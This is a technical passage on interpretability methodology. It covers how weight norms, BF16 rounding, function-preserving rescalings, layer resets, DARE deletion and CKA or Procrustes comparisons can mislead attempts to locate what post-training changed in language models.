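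At the low learning rates of reinforcement learning, this affects most weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) derives a threshold of 256 times the learning rate, which is about 0.00026 for a learning rate of 0.000001. If a weight is much larger than this, a single Adam step is usually too small to change its BF16 value. Training code usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps add up until the rounded value changes. In training that uses BF16 alone, those steps are lost.

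*Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that this "weight sticking" slows learning, and counters it by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on the value before rounding. Two runs that differ only in their rounding rule could produce models with different sets of unchanged weights.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) counts weights whose BF16 value is the same before and after training. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards consistently left more weights unchanged than SFT did. In one released 1.5-billion-parameter model, 36.3% of weights were unchanged. These counts describe the stored model accurately, but an unchanged weight may still have received many small updates that never crossed a rounding boundary.

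### Different weights, same function

A more basic difficulty is that many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. In Llama-style models, the MLP has three matrices:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Multiplying $W_{\text{up}}$ by a constant $c$ and dividing $W_{\text{down}}$ by $c$ leaves the output the same for every input, because the vector inside the parentheses is scaled by $c$ and the down-projection cancels that factor.

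Applying this rescaling to both the base and the tuned model leaves each model's behavior unchanged, but it multiplies the difference between their up-projections by $c$ and divides the difference between their down-projections by $c$. If both base matrices have a norm of 100, and post-training changed the up-projection by 1 and the down-projection by 5, the combined change has a raw norm of 5.1 and a relative norm of 3.6%. These become 4.2 and 1.0% with $c = 4$, and 20 and 5.0% with $c = 1/4$.

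Choosing a different $c$ for each layer could move the peak of the raw depth profile to any layer. The relative norm of a whole layer can also change, but it always stays between the smallest and largest relative norms of the layer's individual matrices. The individual matrices' relative norms don't change, because $c$ cancels in each ratio.

In practice, pretraining sets the scale of each layer, and weight decay favors up- and down-projections of similar size, which probably keeps real models away from extreme values of $c$. But the function a layer computes does not determine the layer's scale. The argument applies only to finished models. If developers rescaled the base model before post-training, Adam would still take steps of about the same size, so training would produce a different tuned model.

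Computing relative norms matrix by matrix solves this problem, but the learned gains in normalization cause a related one. Before a block reads the residual stream, normalization multiplies each entry of the vector by its gain. Since $W(g \odot x) = (W\,\text{diag}(g))\,x$, one can fold the gains $g$ into the next matrix by multiplying each column by its gain, and then set the gains to 1. This too leaves the function unchanged, but it changes how much each column contributes to the relative norm.

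If a matrix has two columns, each with a norm of 10, and post-training changes the first by 1 and the second by 0.1, the relative change is 7.1%. Folding in gains of 0.1 and 2 shrinks the first column and enlarges the second, which lowers the relative change to 1.1%. If post-training also altered the gains, only the folded matrix includes that change.

Attention weights can change in even more ways without affecting what the model computes. A head's value and output matrices act as a product, $W_O W_V$, which stays the same if they are replaced with $A^{-1} W_V$ and $W_O A$ for any invertible matrix $A$. A suitable $A$ can enlarge the directions that post-training changed and shrink the others, which alters the relative norm of each matrix's change. Comparing the products before and after post-training avoids this.

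Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, studied a score for how strongly one attention head feeds into another. The score divides the Frobenius norm of a product of matrices by the norms of its factors. It changed substantially when they simplified the weights with the standard preprocessing of TransformerLens, a library for studying model internals. The score compares parts of a single model, so it does not show how much a base-to-tuned comparison would change, but it relies on the same kind of normalization. Researchers who report weight norms should therefore state whether they used the weights as released or after preprocessing.

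### Small denominators

Dividing a weight change by the base norm removes the effect of matrix size, but makes the result depend on how large the weights were originally. If each entry moves by 0.0001, a matrix with typical weights of 0.02 changes by 0.5%, and one with typical weights of 0.005 changes by 2%. Because Adam moves weights by similar amounts whatever their size, a profile of relative change can be little more than an inverted profile of the base weights. This doesn't happen if training equalizes the relative updates, as in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*.

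Sometimes the larger percentage is the better description. A matrix may have small weights because its inputs are large, and then a small absolute change can have a considerable effect. In other cases a matrix is small because it contributes almost nothing, and doubling it would make no difference to the model. The ratio doesn't distinguish these cases. It is least reliable for parameters that start near zero, such as some bias vectors, and undefined for those that start at exactly zero.

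### Weighting the change by the inputs

The Frobenius norm does have a simple interpretation in terms of effect. If inputs pointed equally in all directions, its square would be proportional to the average squared change in the matrix's output. Real inputs favor some directions heavily and barely use others. A better measure of local effect therefore uses the inputs $x$ that the matrix actually receives on a probe set:

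$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2 = \text{tr}(\Delta W \, \Sigma \, \Delta W^{\top}), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^{\top}]$$

A change along directions that never occur in the input now adds nothing to the value, while a rank-one change along a common direction adds a lot. Folding the normalization gain into the matrix has no effect, because the input scales by the inverse factor. Rescaling the MLP doesn't affect the value for the down-projection, which writes to the residual stream, but it still multiplies the value for the up-projection by $c^2$. For matrices whose output stays inside a block, one should therefore also divide by the mean squared norm of the base output, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W_{\text{base}}\,x \rVert^2$.

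The price is that the result now depends on the choice of texts. It also depends on which model supplies the inputs, because the tuned model's earlier layers have changed what later ones receive. The total difference in a matrix's output splits into two terms:

$$W_{\text{tuned}}\,x_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}\,x_{\text{base}} = \Delta W\,x_{\text{base}} + W_{\text{tuned}}\,(x_{\text{tuned}} - x_{\text{base}})$$

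The first term is the effect of the matrix's own change, and the second is the effect of changes in earlier layers. Using the base model's inputs isolates the first term, but it can miss a change that acts only on signals post-training introduced in earlier layers. In the ten-layer example, if retraining made layer 9 amplify the "French" signal more strongly, the change would show no effect on the base model's inputs, which don't contain that signal.

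Even with the right inputs, this measures only local disturbance. An up-projection's output may change for neurons whose gate is closed, in which case the next step multiplies the difference by nearly zero. Changes in two matrices may cancel. A block may write a large difference into the residual stream along a direction that no later layer uses, or that doesn't affect the behavior being studied. A slight change along the direction that controls refusal could matter more than any of these.

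### Similar norms with very different effects

A May 2026 study by Sehanobish and Lovering provides the clearest recent evidence that the size of a weight change does not always match its effect. They used LoRA, which adds a product $BA$ to each weight matrix. They kept $A$ fixed at random values, started $B$ at zero, and trained only a small number of entries of $B$, between 10,000 and 50,000 in most of the reinforcement learning runs. In some runs they chose the entries at random, and in others they chose those with the largest gradient scores in a brief test before training.

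Under GRPO, the choice of entries made a large difference. Qwen2.5-7B solved 53.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems before training and 55.2% after training random LoRA entries. Training selected entries raised this to 74.8–76.0%, about the same as training all of LoRA (74.6%). The largest gain, from 9.5% to 64.2% for the 1.5B model on GSM8K, is harder to interpret because another table in the paper lists the same base model at 44.5%.

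The random entries changed about as much in norm as the selected entries, but the model's predictions hardly changed. Sehanobish and Lovering compared the 25 most likely next tokens before and after training, on the text of 100 problems. With random entries, 1% to 3% of this list differed from the base model's, depending on the model. With entries selected by one of their two scores, 12% to 24% differed. This fits how Adam works, since it keeps moving a weight even when the weight's gradient is mostly noise.

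The norms in this comparison are totals for the whole model. The selected entries are concentrated in a few matrices, with 70% to 98% of them in the first five layers of the base Qwen models, while the random ones are spread throughout. A layer-by-layer profile would therefore distinguish the two kinds of run. The experiment shows that we can't infer a behavioral effect from the size of the change alone.

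Sehanobish and Lovering also checked whether the high-scoring entries move most when training is free to change all of $B$. The squared change of these entries was 1.4 to 2.1 times that of random entries under GRPO, but less than half that of random entries under SFT. In adapters trained with GRPO, setting high-scoring entries back to zero reduced accuracy by up to 12.2 percentage points more than doing the same to random entries. The size of an entry's change was at best a weak guide to its importance, and the relation reversed under SFT.

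Choosing entries by size would also have favored the wrong type of matrix. The MLP's gate and up matrices hold about 77% of the entries in $B$ but only 16% to 44% of the selected ones, while the value matrices hold about 1% of the entries in $B$ and 21% to 39% of the selected ones. These proportions come from Qwen models learning mathematics and may not apply to refusals or instruction following. The choice of entries also mattered much less under SFT, where random entries usually scored within a percentage point of the selected ones on seven general benchmarks.

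### Resetting layers

A direct way to test whether a layer's change matters is to undo it. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) did this in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* with image classifiers trained from scratch. After training, they reset one layer at a time to its random starting weights, left the others as trained, and measured the error without retraining.

Zhang and colleagues found that resetting the first layer of a small network for recognizing handwritten digits destroyed its performance, while resetting any later layer did little harm. They also measured how far each layer had moved, using both the per-parameter norm and the largest change in any single weight, but neither measure was obviously related to the damage from a reset. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) summarizes their results for convolutional networks in stronger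 terms, stating that later layers tended to change a lot by both measures yet tolerated being reset.

Many layers were exceptions in one network trained with batch normalization. Resetting one of these layers to its weights after the first pass over the data hurt performance more than resetting it to its random starting weights. The weights were farther from their starting values after that first pass than at the end of training, so distance seemed to track the drop in performance. This relation was no longer clear on a harder dataset.

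Resetting several layers together may damage a network even if resetting each one alone does not. ResNet-152, which has residual connections like those of a transformer, had an error rate of 8.5% on small images. Resetting one block raised this to 8.7% on average. Resetting all the blocks that seemed dispensable at once did serious damage, although Zhang and colleagues found groupings in which about half the layers could be reset together. A harmless reset therefore shows only that the network can perform well without one layer's change when the other layers keep theirs, not that the change does nothing.

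These networks started from random weights and were trained by plain gradient descent with momentum, in which a larger gradient produces a larger step. Post-training instead starts from a capable model and usually uses Adam. The corresponding test for a language model is to replace a layer of the tuned model with the same layer from the base model, which is a form of weight patching.

### Deleting most of the change

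*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu et al., 2023) introduced DARE, a method for merging models that sets a random share $p$ of the entries in $\Delta W$ to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. This rescaling keeps each matrix's expected output the same. In models tuned with SFT, DARE could usually delete 90% of these entries without much loss in performance. It could delete 99% in a 70B mathematics model, but the 7B and 13B versions failed at that level.

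DARE makes the weight change larger by the Frobenius norm, so its results do not show that a small change is enough. Deleting a share $p$ of the entries and rescaling the others multiplies the expected squared norm by $1/(1-p)$, so the norm grows about 3.2-fold at 90% and tenfold at 99%. Deleting the same entries without rescaling shrinks the norm to about a third at 90%, and this version did much worse. In a 7B mathematics model at 90% deletion, the cosine similarity to the original tuned model's states stayed above 0.95 with rescaling and fell to about 0.68 without it.

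Yu and colleagues also compared DARE's random deletion with deleting the smallest changes first. Random deletion usually worked better, especially when they deleted a large share of the changes. Many small changes together evidently contribute something that the large ones cannot replace.

Whether DARE works depends on the size of the weight changes. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) explains the method with a first-order approximation, in which the effect of each edit on the loss is the weight's change times its gradient. Over many random deletions, these effects roughly cancel. The approximation holds only for small changes.

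Yu and colleagues found a case where DARE fails. WizardCoder-Python-13B descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama, which was trained on 500 billion more tokens of code. Its weights mostly differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, and DARE works on those differences. But they often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01, and deleting just 10% of that difference reduced the model's score on a programming test from 63% to zero. A small norm is therefore useful evidence that simple approximations will hold, although it does not show which layers matter.

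### Weight change and reorganization in reasoning models

In November 2026, Lee and colleagues tested whether layer-by-layer weight change can identify the layers that carry a skill. They compared base models with versions trained to reason, in six sets of Ministral, Qwen and Llama models. For each model, they used CKA to measure how similar the activations are at different places in the network, then condensed the result into one coordinate per layer. They call this coordinate a gradient, a term from brain imaging that is unrelated to the gradient of a loss. A layer's displacement is the distance its coordinate moves between the base and the reasoning model.

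As a control, they computed the relative Frobenius norm of the weight change in each layer, over all its weights. Displacement had distinct peaks, while the weight change was spread across the layers. Across twelve comparisons, which covered instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained versions of the six base models, the median rank correlation between the two profiles was −0.014. Individual models could still have correlations of opposite sign, but the near-zero median rules out weight change as a general substitute for displacement.

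Lee and colleagues then copied a span of layers from each reasoning model into the matching instruction-tuned model and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. In all 18 comparisons, spans chosen by displacement gave higher average accuracy than equally wide spans at the peak of relative weight change, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Copying the layers with the largest relative change lowered the instruction-tuned model's accuracy in 10 of the 18 cases and raised it in 5.

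Some of the 18 differences are well under a percentage point, and the three problem sets contain only 87, 30 and 30 problems. Choosing spans by weight change also worked no better than choosing the middle of the network. Copying layers into another model tests whether they transfer, but a layer could be essential to the reasoning model without being useful elsewhere.

In four of the six models, the relative norm of the weight change peaked near the input, whereas the raw norm of the change in OLMo2-13B's attention matrices rose toward the output. This contrast cannot be attributed to normalization alone, because the two studies also differ in models, training and choice of matrices. Still, post-training does not always change the late layers most.

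## Why do internal states differ most in late layers?

Zhao et al. and Li et al. both found that the internal states of a base model and a tuned model usually differ most near the output, but the weights do not always change most there. This is partly because each layer passes on the differences it receives, so the state after a late layer reflects every weight change before it. A rival explanation is that training changes late layers more. Some measures may also exaggerate the change at the last layer.

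### How differences accumulate

Let $h_l$ be the base model's states after layer $l$, at all token positions, and $h'_l$ the tuned model's. Let $F_l$ and $F'_l$ stand for everything that layer $l$ adds to the residual stream in each model. The difference $\delta_l = h'_l - h_l$ then develops as follows:

$$\delta_{l+1} = \underbrace{\delta_l}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{F_{l+1}(h'_l) - F_{l+1}(h_l)}_{\text{response}} + \underbrace{F'_{l+1}(h'_l) - F_{l+1}(h'_l)}_{\text{new}}$$

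The equation is exact. The inherited term is carried over unchanged from layer $l$. The response term is the change in the base layer's output caused by the inherited difference in its input. Only the last term depends on how post-training altered layer $l+1$.

Suppose post-training changed only layer 2 of a six-layer model, and that layer now adds one unit of a signal that the base model lacks. Each later layer keeps its pretrained weights, which happen to amplify the signal by 50%.

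| Layer | Inherited | Response | New | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 0 | 3.38 |
| 6 | 3.38 | 1.69 | 0 | 5.06 |

Layers 3 to 6 are identical in the two models, but the models' internal states still differ at those layers, and the difference after layer 6 is five times the difference after layer 2. A researcher looking for the largest difference would therefore pick layer 6.

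A difference between internal states grows across layers only if later layers amplify it or if their own weights have changed too. If the later layers did not respond to the difference, it would stay at 1. If each of them halved it, it would shrink to 0.06 by layer 6.

Errors also carry over from earlier layers to later ones when researchers compress models. In *STAT*, Flynn, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) removed attention heads and neurons from transformers and adjusted the remaining weights to compensate. They could fit each adjustment to one layer alone, or rerun the data through the compressed network so that the fit also accounted for errors from earlier layers. The second method helped in deeper networks such as Llama, which suggests that these errors are large enough to matter there.

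### Giving both versions of a layer the same input

The similarity curves of Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues are cumulative, because each model computes its states from its own earlier layers. A simple cumulative measure, averaged over a probe set, is

$$D_{\text{cum}}(l) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h'_l - h_l \rVert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

A local measure gives both versions of layer $l$ the same input, here the base model's state:

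$$D_{\text{local}}(l) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F'_l(h_{l-1}) - F_l(h_{l-1}) \rVert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F_l(h_{l-1}) \rVert}$$

In the six-layer example, the local measure's numerator is 1 at layer 2 and zero everywhere else, while the cumulative measure's numerator rises from layer 2 to the output. Computing the local profile takes little extra work. The researcher runs the base model once, saves the input to each layer, and passes it to the tuned version of that layer.

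*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) defines a layer's contribution within one model as its output minus its input, $h_{l+1} - h_l$. Comparing the contributions of a base and a tuned model would remove the difference inherited from earlier layers but keep each layer's response to it. In the example, the contributions would differ by 1 at layer 2, 0.5 at layer 3 and 1.69 at layer 6, so the profile would still peak at the output.

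It is worth repeating the calculation with the tuned model's states as the shared input, because base states lack any signals that post-training introduced. The cumulative measure remains valid whichever states are used. For example, predicting whether a probe will still work at layer 50 requires the total difference at that layer, regardless of which layers produced it.

### How the growing residual stream hides a change

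The size of a difference also has to be judged relative to the norm of the residual stream, which grows with depth. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) credits Heimersheim and Turner with observing in 2023 that this norm grows exponentially in several language models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that it grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B across the layers it analyzed.

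Some of the growth in the residual stream's norm comes simply from adding vectors. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if $L$ layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is $L$, so the stream's norm is about $\sqrt{L}$. A later layer must therefore write a vector of about that length to have a comparable influence. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes this as a dilution problem in which the stream keeps growing while normalization holds each block's input at a constant size, so deeper blocks have to learn ever larger outputs.

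Suppose a layer's altered weights add a difference of length 1, at right angles to the stream. If the stream has length 10, the difference is 10% of it, and the cosine similarity between the two models' streams is 0.995. At length 44, the same difference is only 2.3% of the stream, and the cosine similarity is 0.9997. The difference also has less effect on the next block, because the block's input is normalized. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) says that, because of this normalization, the stream's magnitude hardly matters in the forward pass, although it does matter in the backward pass, where training computes the gradients.

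Dilution therefore makes a late peak in cosine distance harder to get. If every layer adds an independent vector of length 1, and post-training changes each one by an independent vector of length 0.05, the stream and the difference both grow as the square root of depth, ignoring the response term. The relative difference then stays at 5%. If the changes all point the same way instead, the difference grows in proportion to depth, and the relative difference reaches 10% after 4 layers and 40% after 64. So a relative measure rises late only if the changes reinforce one another, layers amplify them, or the changes are larger late in the network.

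Absolute distance has the opposite bias because late layers write larger vectors, so a 1% change in a layer's output produces a larger difference there than in an early layer. Zhao and colleagues found that the spectral norm of the states rises above 500 near the output, with almost the same curve in the base and tuned models. This growth may explain part of the jump in distance they report over the last few layers, but it cannot explain the late drops in cosine similarity and CKA, since neither measure depends on overall scale.

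Cosine similarity can also stay high even when other measures show a larger change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the raw states before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.96. The study also used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses each state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Autoencoders can exaggerate small shifts, because a feature may switch off completely when the state moves slightly, but the difference again grew with depth. After 2,000 steps of training on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity between these features was 0.87 at layer 7, 0.83 at layer 13 and 0.56 at layer 22.

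### Change toward the output in 189 of 190 runs

Larger weight updates in late layers could still explain the larger state differences there, without any accumulation. Harada and colleagues found larger weight changes in upper layers across their many SFT runs. Billa tested this explanation in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, published in April 2026, with 240 training runs on 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models include bidirectional transformers such as BERT, generative transformers such as GPT-2, and two recurrent architectures.

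The core of the study is 190 standard training runs on Wikipedia text. They cover nine of the smaller models, with four or five training objectives per model and five training setups. Billa ran 290 mathematical and relational probe inputs through each model before and after training, and compared its internal states at seven depths, from 10% of the way through the network to the output.

The main measure was Procrustes distance. Put the states of the two models in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input, subtract the average row from each, and scale each matrix to a Frobenius norm of 1. The distance is what remains after the best possible rotation or reflection $Q$:

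$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q^{\top}Q = I} \lVert X - YQ \rVert_F$$

The measure is 0 if the two clouds of points have the same shape, and it is never more than $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Rotating a whole cloud doesn't change the measure, even though it would change what later layers with fixed weights compute.

Billa summarized each run by the slope of distance against depth, where depth runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 standard runs, and CKA gave the same sign in every run where Billa computed both measures. The exception was a run of CodeGen, a code model, where the largest change was at the shallowest depth. In eight of nine models, slopes were steeper when the new objective was further from the pretraining objective. Slopes remained positive at larger scales, up to 6.9 billion parameters.

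Even when the slope is positive, the largest change can come before the output. This happened in 8 of the 20 standard runs of Pythia-160m. When Billa trained this model with SimCSE, which pulls two versions of the same sentence together and pushes different sentences apart, the distance reached 1.18 at 40% of the depth and fell to 0.57 at the output.

One of the five setups favored late layers by design, lowering the learning rate by 5% per layer from the output down. In a 24-layer model, this gives the first layer about 31% of the last layer's learning rate. The general pattern also appeared when all layers had the same learning rate, so the lower rates in early layers did not cause it.

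In another setup, Billa froze the lower half of the layers and trained the rest, so differences in the upper half could not have accumulated from weight changes in the lower half. In the four small transformers trained to predict the next token, the distance at the output was still 84% to 93% of what it was when all layers trained at one learning rate. Most of the final difference evidently does not require changes in the lower half. However, the upper layers may have changed more to compensate, and they still pass differences to one another.

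### Taking equal steps in every layer

To test the effect of update size, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every optimizer step. If Adam's step for layer $l$ is $U_l$, the equal-step control replaces it with

$$\Delta W_l = 0.001 \, \frac{\lVert W_l \rVert_F}{\lVert U_l \rVert_F} \, U_l$$

Each layer keeps the direction that Adam chose, but always moves by 0.1% of its current norm. If the late rise came only from larger relative updates, it should disappear. The results for next-token prediction, the tested objective closest to SFT, were mixed:

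| Model | Slope, standard training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | about 0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The rise became steeper in GPT-2, OPT-125m and Pythia-1.4B, so it does not require larger late updates. The slope fell by more than half in OPT-1.3B and disappeared in Pythia-160m. Billa first linked this to the design of the blocks. In GPT-2 and OPT, the MLP reads the stream after attention has updated it, while in Pythia both read the same state and write to it independently. But the ordering reversed at the larger scale, where Pythia had the steeper slope. With so few models, the effect of block design remains unclear.

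In Pythia-160m, the distance peaks in the middle layers. Under equal steps, it rises from 0.37 at 10% of the depth to 0.96 at 40%, then falls to 0.48 at the output. A straight line fitted to this rise and fall is flat, which explains the zero for this model.

Using equal steps changed the amount of training as well as its distribution across layers. Averaged over the seven depths, the distance was five times as large as under standard training in Pythia-160m and almost twice as large in GPT-2. Each larger-model run took 15,625 steps, which would have moved the weights about 12.5% from their starting values even if the steps had pointed in random directions. The control fixes only the length of each step, so layers whose gradients keep pointing in similar directions still move further overall.

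With SimCSE, the late rise vanished under the equal-step control in all four small text-generating transformers. But according to Billa, this objective gives their early layers almost no gradient, and the control enlarges what little there is until noise dominates the updates. A flat profile therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training has no natural tendency to change late layers, because the control may have pushed the early layers in arbitrary directions.

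Equal relative steps can have different functional effects across layers, because relative norms depend on how large the weights were to begin with. Billa suggests weighting the steps by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. A local measure computed on shared inputs would more directly show whether the control had equalized the functional effects across layers.

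Billa did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kinds of training most relevant to alignment. Zhao and colleagues did find a late drop in similarity after SFT on instructions, but they did not equalize the updates. Reinforcement learning may change internal states much less. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found cosines of at least 0.9998 between base states and those of several models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning.

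Tsatsos also tracked one safety-related direction, from the average state on safe prompts to the average state on unsafe ones. After instruction tuning or reasoning training, this direction had rotated at every layer, by 17 to 35 degrees at the layers chosen for probing. So even if internal states change most near the output overall, we cannot infer from this where a particular feature changed.

### The jump at the last layer of GPT-2 and OPT

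GPT-2 and OPT have the most extreme profiles in Billa's study. Of the summed change in CKA over the seven depths, 98% in GPT-2 medium and 100% in OPT-125m falls at the final depth. Change measured by Procrustes distance is less concentrated there. In the standard next-token runs, the final depth accounts for 62% of the summed distance in GPT-2 and 56% in OPT. At 90% of GPT-2's depth, the change is 0.147 by Procrustes distance but only 0.001 by CKA.

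A few dominant dimensions could explain this gap, because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the states vary most. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found very large activations in GPT-2 models. In models where such activations occur in the middle layers, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance there. If training doesn't change these directions, CKA will stay near 1 however much the others change. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in LLaMA2-7B the largest activations appear at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. As they shrink, changes in the other directions could suddenly start to lower CKA.

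A result from Billa's runs with the lower half of GPT-2's layers frozen fits this account. The Procrustes distance was 0.091 at 10% of the depth, presumably because the token embeddings had changed, but it dropped to 0.016 by 25%, even though the weights in between had not changed. A few huge activations emerging there would lower the distance by making everything else a smaller share of the total.

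This explanation is an inference, but researchers could test it with existing methods. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) recomputed similarities between token representations after removing the one, three or five most influential dimensions. *LastOPD* (2026) recomputed CKA without the largest 1% of dimensions, in models where the largest was 32 to 83 times the median. If removing the dominant dimensions spread GPT-2's change more evenly over the layers, those dimensions would be at least partly responsible for the jump.

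The jump could also come from how the software stores states. The GPT-2 code reproduced in TextFlint's *Source code for transformers.models.gpt2.modeling_gpt2* applies a final normalization to the last state before storing it, but not to the earlier ones. Tsatsos found the same for Qwen2 and Llama models in Hugging Face's transformers library, which Billa used to load GPT-2. If Billa read the stored states directly, only the last of the seven depths includes the final normalization. This normalization rescales each dimension by a learned gain, which can shrink a dominant dimension and expose differences in the rest.

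Both explanations fit OLMo 2 less well. Its CKA begins to fall around layer 56 of 64, well before any final normalization. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that the largest activations in the 7B version grow gradually and reach only 30 to 40 in the last layers, compared with about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The late change in OLMo 2 is therefore less likely to be an artifact of the measure, though it could consist largely of differences carried over from earlier layers.

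## What does CKA measure between a base and a tuned model, and what misleads it?

CKA barely registered a change in GPT-2 that Procrustes distance picked up, probably because a few directions with large variance dominate the CKA score. The score also depends on how many inputs the researcher uses, which texts they come from and which tokens represent each text.

### From two sets of states to one number

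*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks trained from different random starting weights. Such networks have no common coordinates, so the third entry of a state in one network doesn't correspond to the third entry in another. CKA therefore compares the inputs with one another inside each network before comparing the networks.

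Put the base model's states in a matrix $X$, with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each of $p$ dimensions, and the tuned model's states in $Y$. Subtract each column's average. Then compute $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$, two $n \times n$ tables that hold the dot product of every pair of inputs. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

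$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle K, L \rangle_F}{\lVert K \rVert_F \, \lVert L \rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

$\langle K, L \rangle_F$ multiplies matching entries of $K$ and $L$ and adds the results. The second form gives the same value from $p \times p$ matrices, which takes less computation when there are more inputs than dimensions.

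Suppose the states have only two dimensions, one for harmfulness and one for language, and post-training doubles the harmfulness signal.

| Prompt | Base state | Tuned state |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Harmful, French | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Harmless, English | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Harmless, French | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) |

In the base model, the dot products of the first prompt with all four prompts are 2, 0, 0 and −2. In the tuned model they are 5, 3, −3 and −5. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives 20 for this row and 80 for the whole table. CKA is 80 divided by the product of the two tables' norms, $\sqrt{32}$ and $\sqrt{272}$, which is 0.86.

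Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best of several versions of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method. In transformers trained to translate, linear CKA lost this advantage. On states taken after the residual addition, its accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 95.2% for one version of CCA. Matching layers across independent networks is also a different task from detecting what fine-tuning changed in one network.

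### Changes that leave CKA at 1

Adding a constant vector to every state, rotating all the states together, or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged. Centering removes the constant vector, rotation preserves dot products, and dividing by the norms cancels the scale. Ignoring these changes is reasonable when comparing independently trained networks. But a tuned model starts from the base model's weights and inherits its coordinates, and its later layers read particular directions in the residual stream.

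Suppose a later layer in the four-prompt example triggers a refusal whenever the first coordinate is positive. Adding 3 to that coordinate for every prompt makes the model refuse everything. Swapping the two coordinates makes it refuse English prompts instead of harmful ones. In both cases, CKA between the old and new states is exactly 1. The swap would do no harm if training had also adapted the later layer to it, but CKA would be 1 either way.

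Overall scale matters less, because each block normalizes the residual stream before using it. But post-training could realistically produce a constant shift by adding much the same "answer as an assistant" signal to every conversation. The simplest safeguard is to report the distance between the two models' average states alongside CKA, as Zhao and colleagues did for OLMo 2.

### One strong direction can hide changes in the others

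Kornblith and colleagues also wrote CKA in terms of the directions in which each model's states vary:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \, \langle u_i^X, u_j^Y \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

Each $\lambda$ is proportional to the variance along one direction, and each $u$ lists where the inputs fall along it. Because the formula multiplies variances, a direction with ten times the variance counts a hundred times as much.

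Suppose a base model's states have two independent directions, with variances 100 and 1, and tuning replaces the weaker one with an unrelated signal of the same variance. CKA is still 0.9999, because the strong direction contributes $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ to the numerator, the weak one contributes nothing, and the denominator is $100^2 + 1^2 = 10{,}001$.

The strong direction can keep CKA high even when it holds a minority of the variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1,000 and 4,095 others have a variance of 1 each, so the strong direction holds about a fifth of the total. Replacing all the others still leaves CKA at 0.996, given enough inputs, while Procrustes distance would be 1.27, close to its maximum of 1.41.

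Very large activations, which often occur at the first token, can create this situation in real models. If every text begins with the same marker, the model's state at that token is the same in every text, because no earlier token can influence it. The effect on CKA depends on what each row of the matrix represents.

When each row is a single token, the first tokens lie far from the others. If texts are 100 tokens long and one dimension has the value 1,000 at the first token and zero elsewhere, that dimension's variance is 9,900. This keeps CKA above 0.9999 even if 4,095 other directions of variance 1 change completely.

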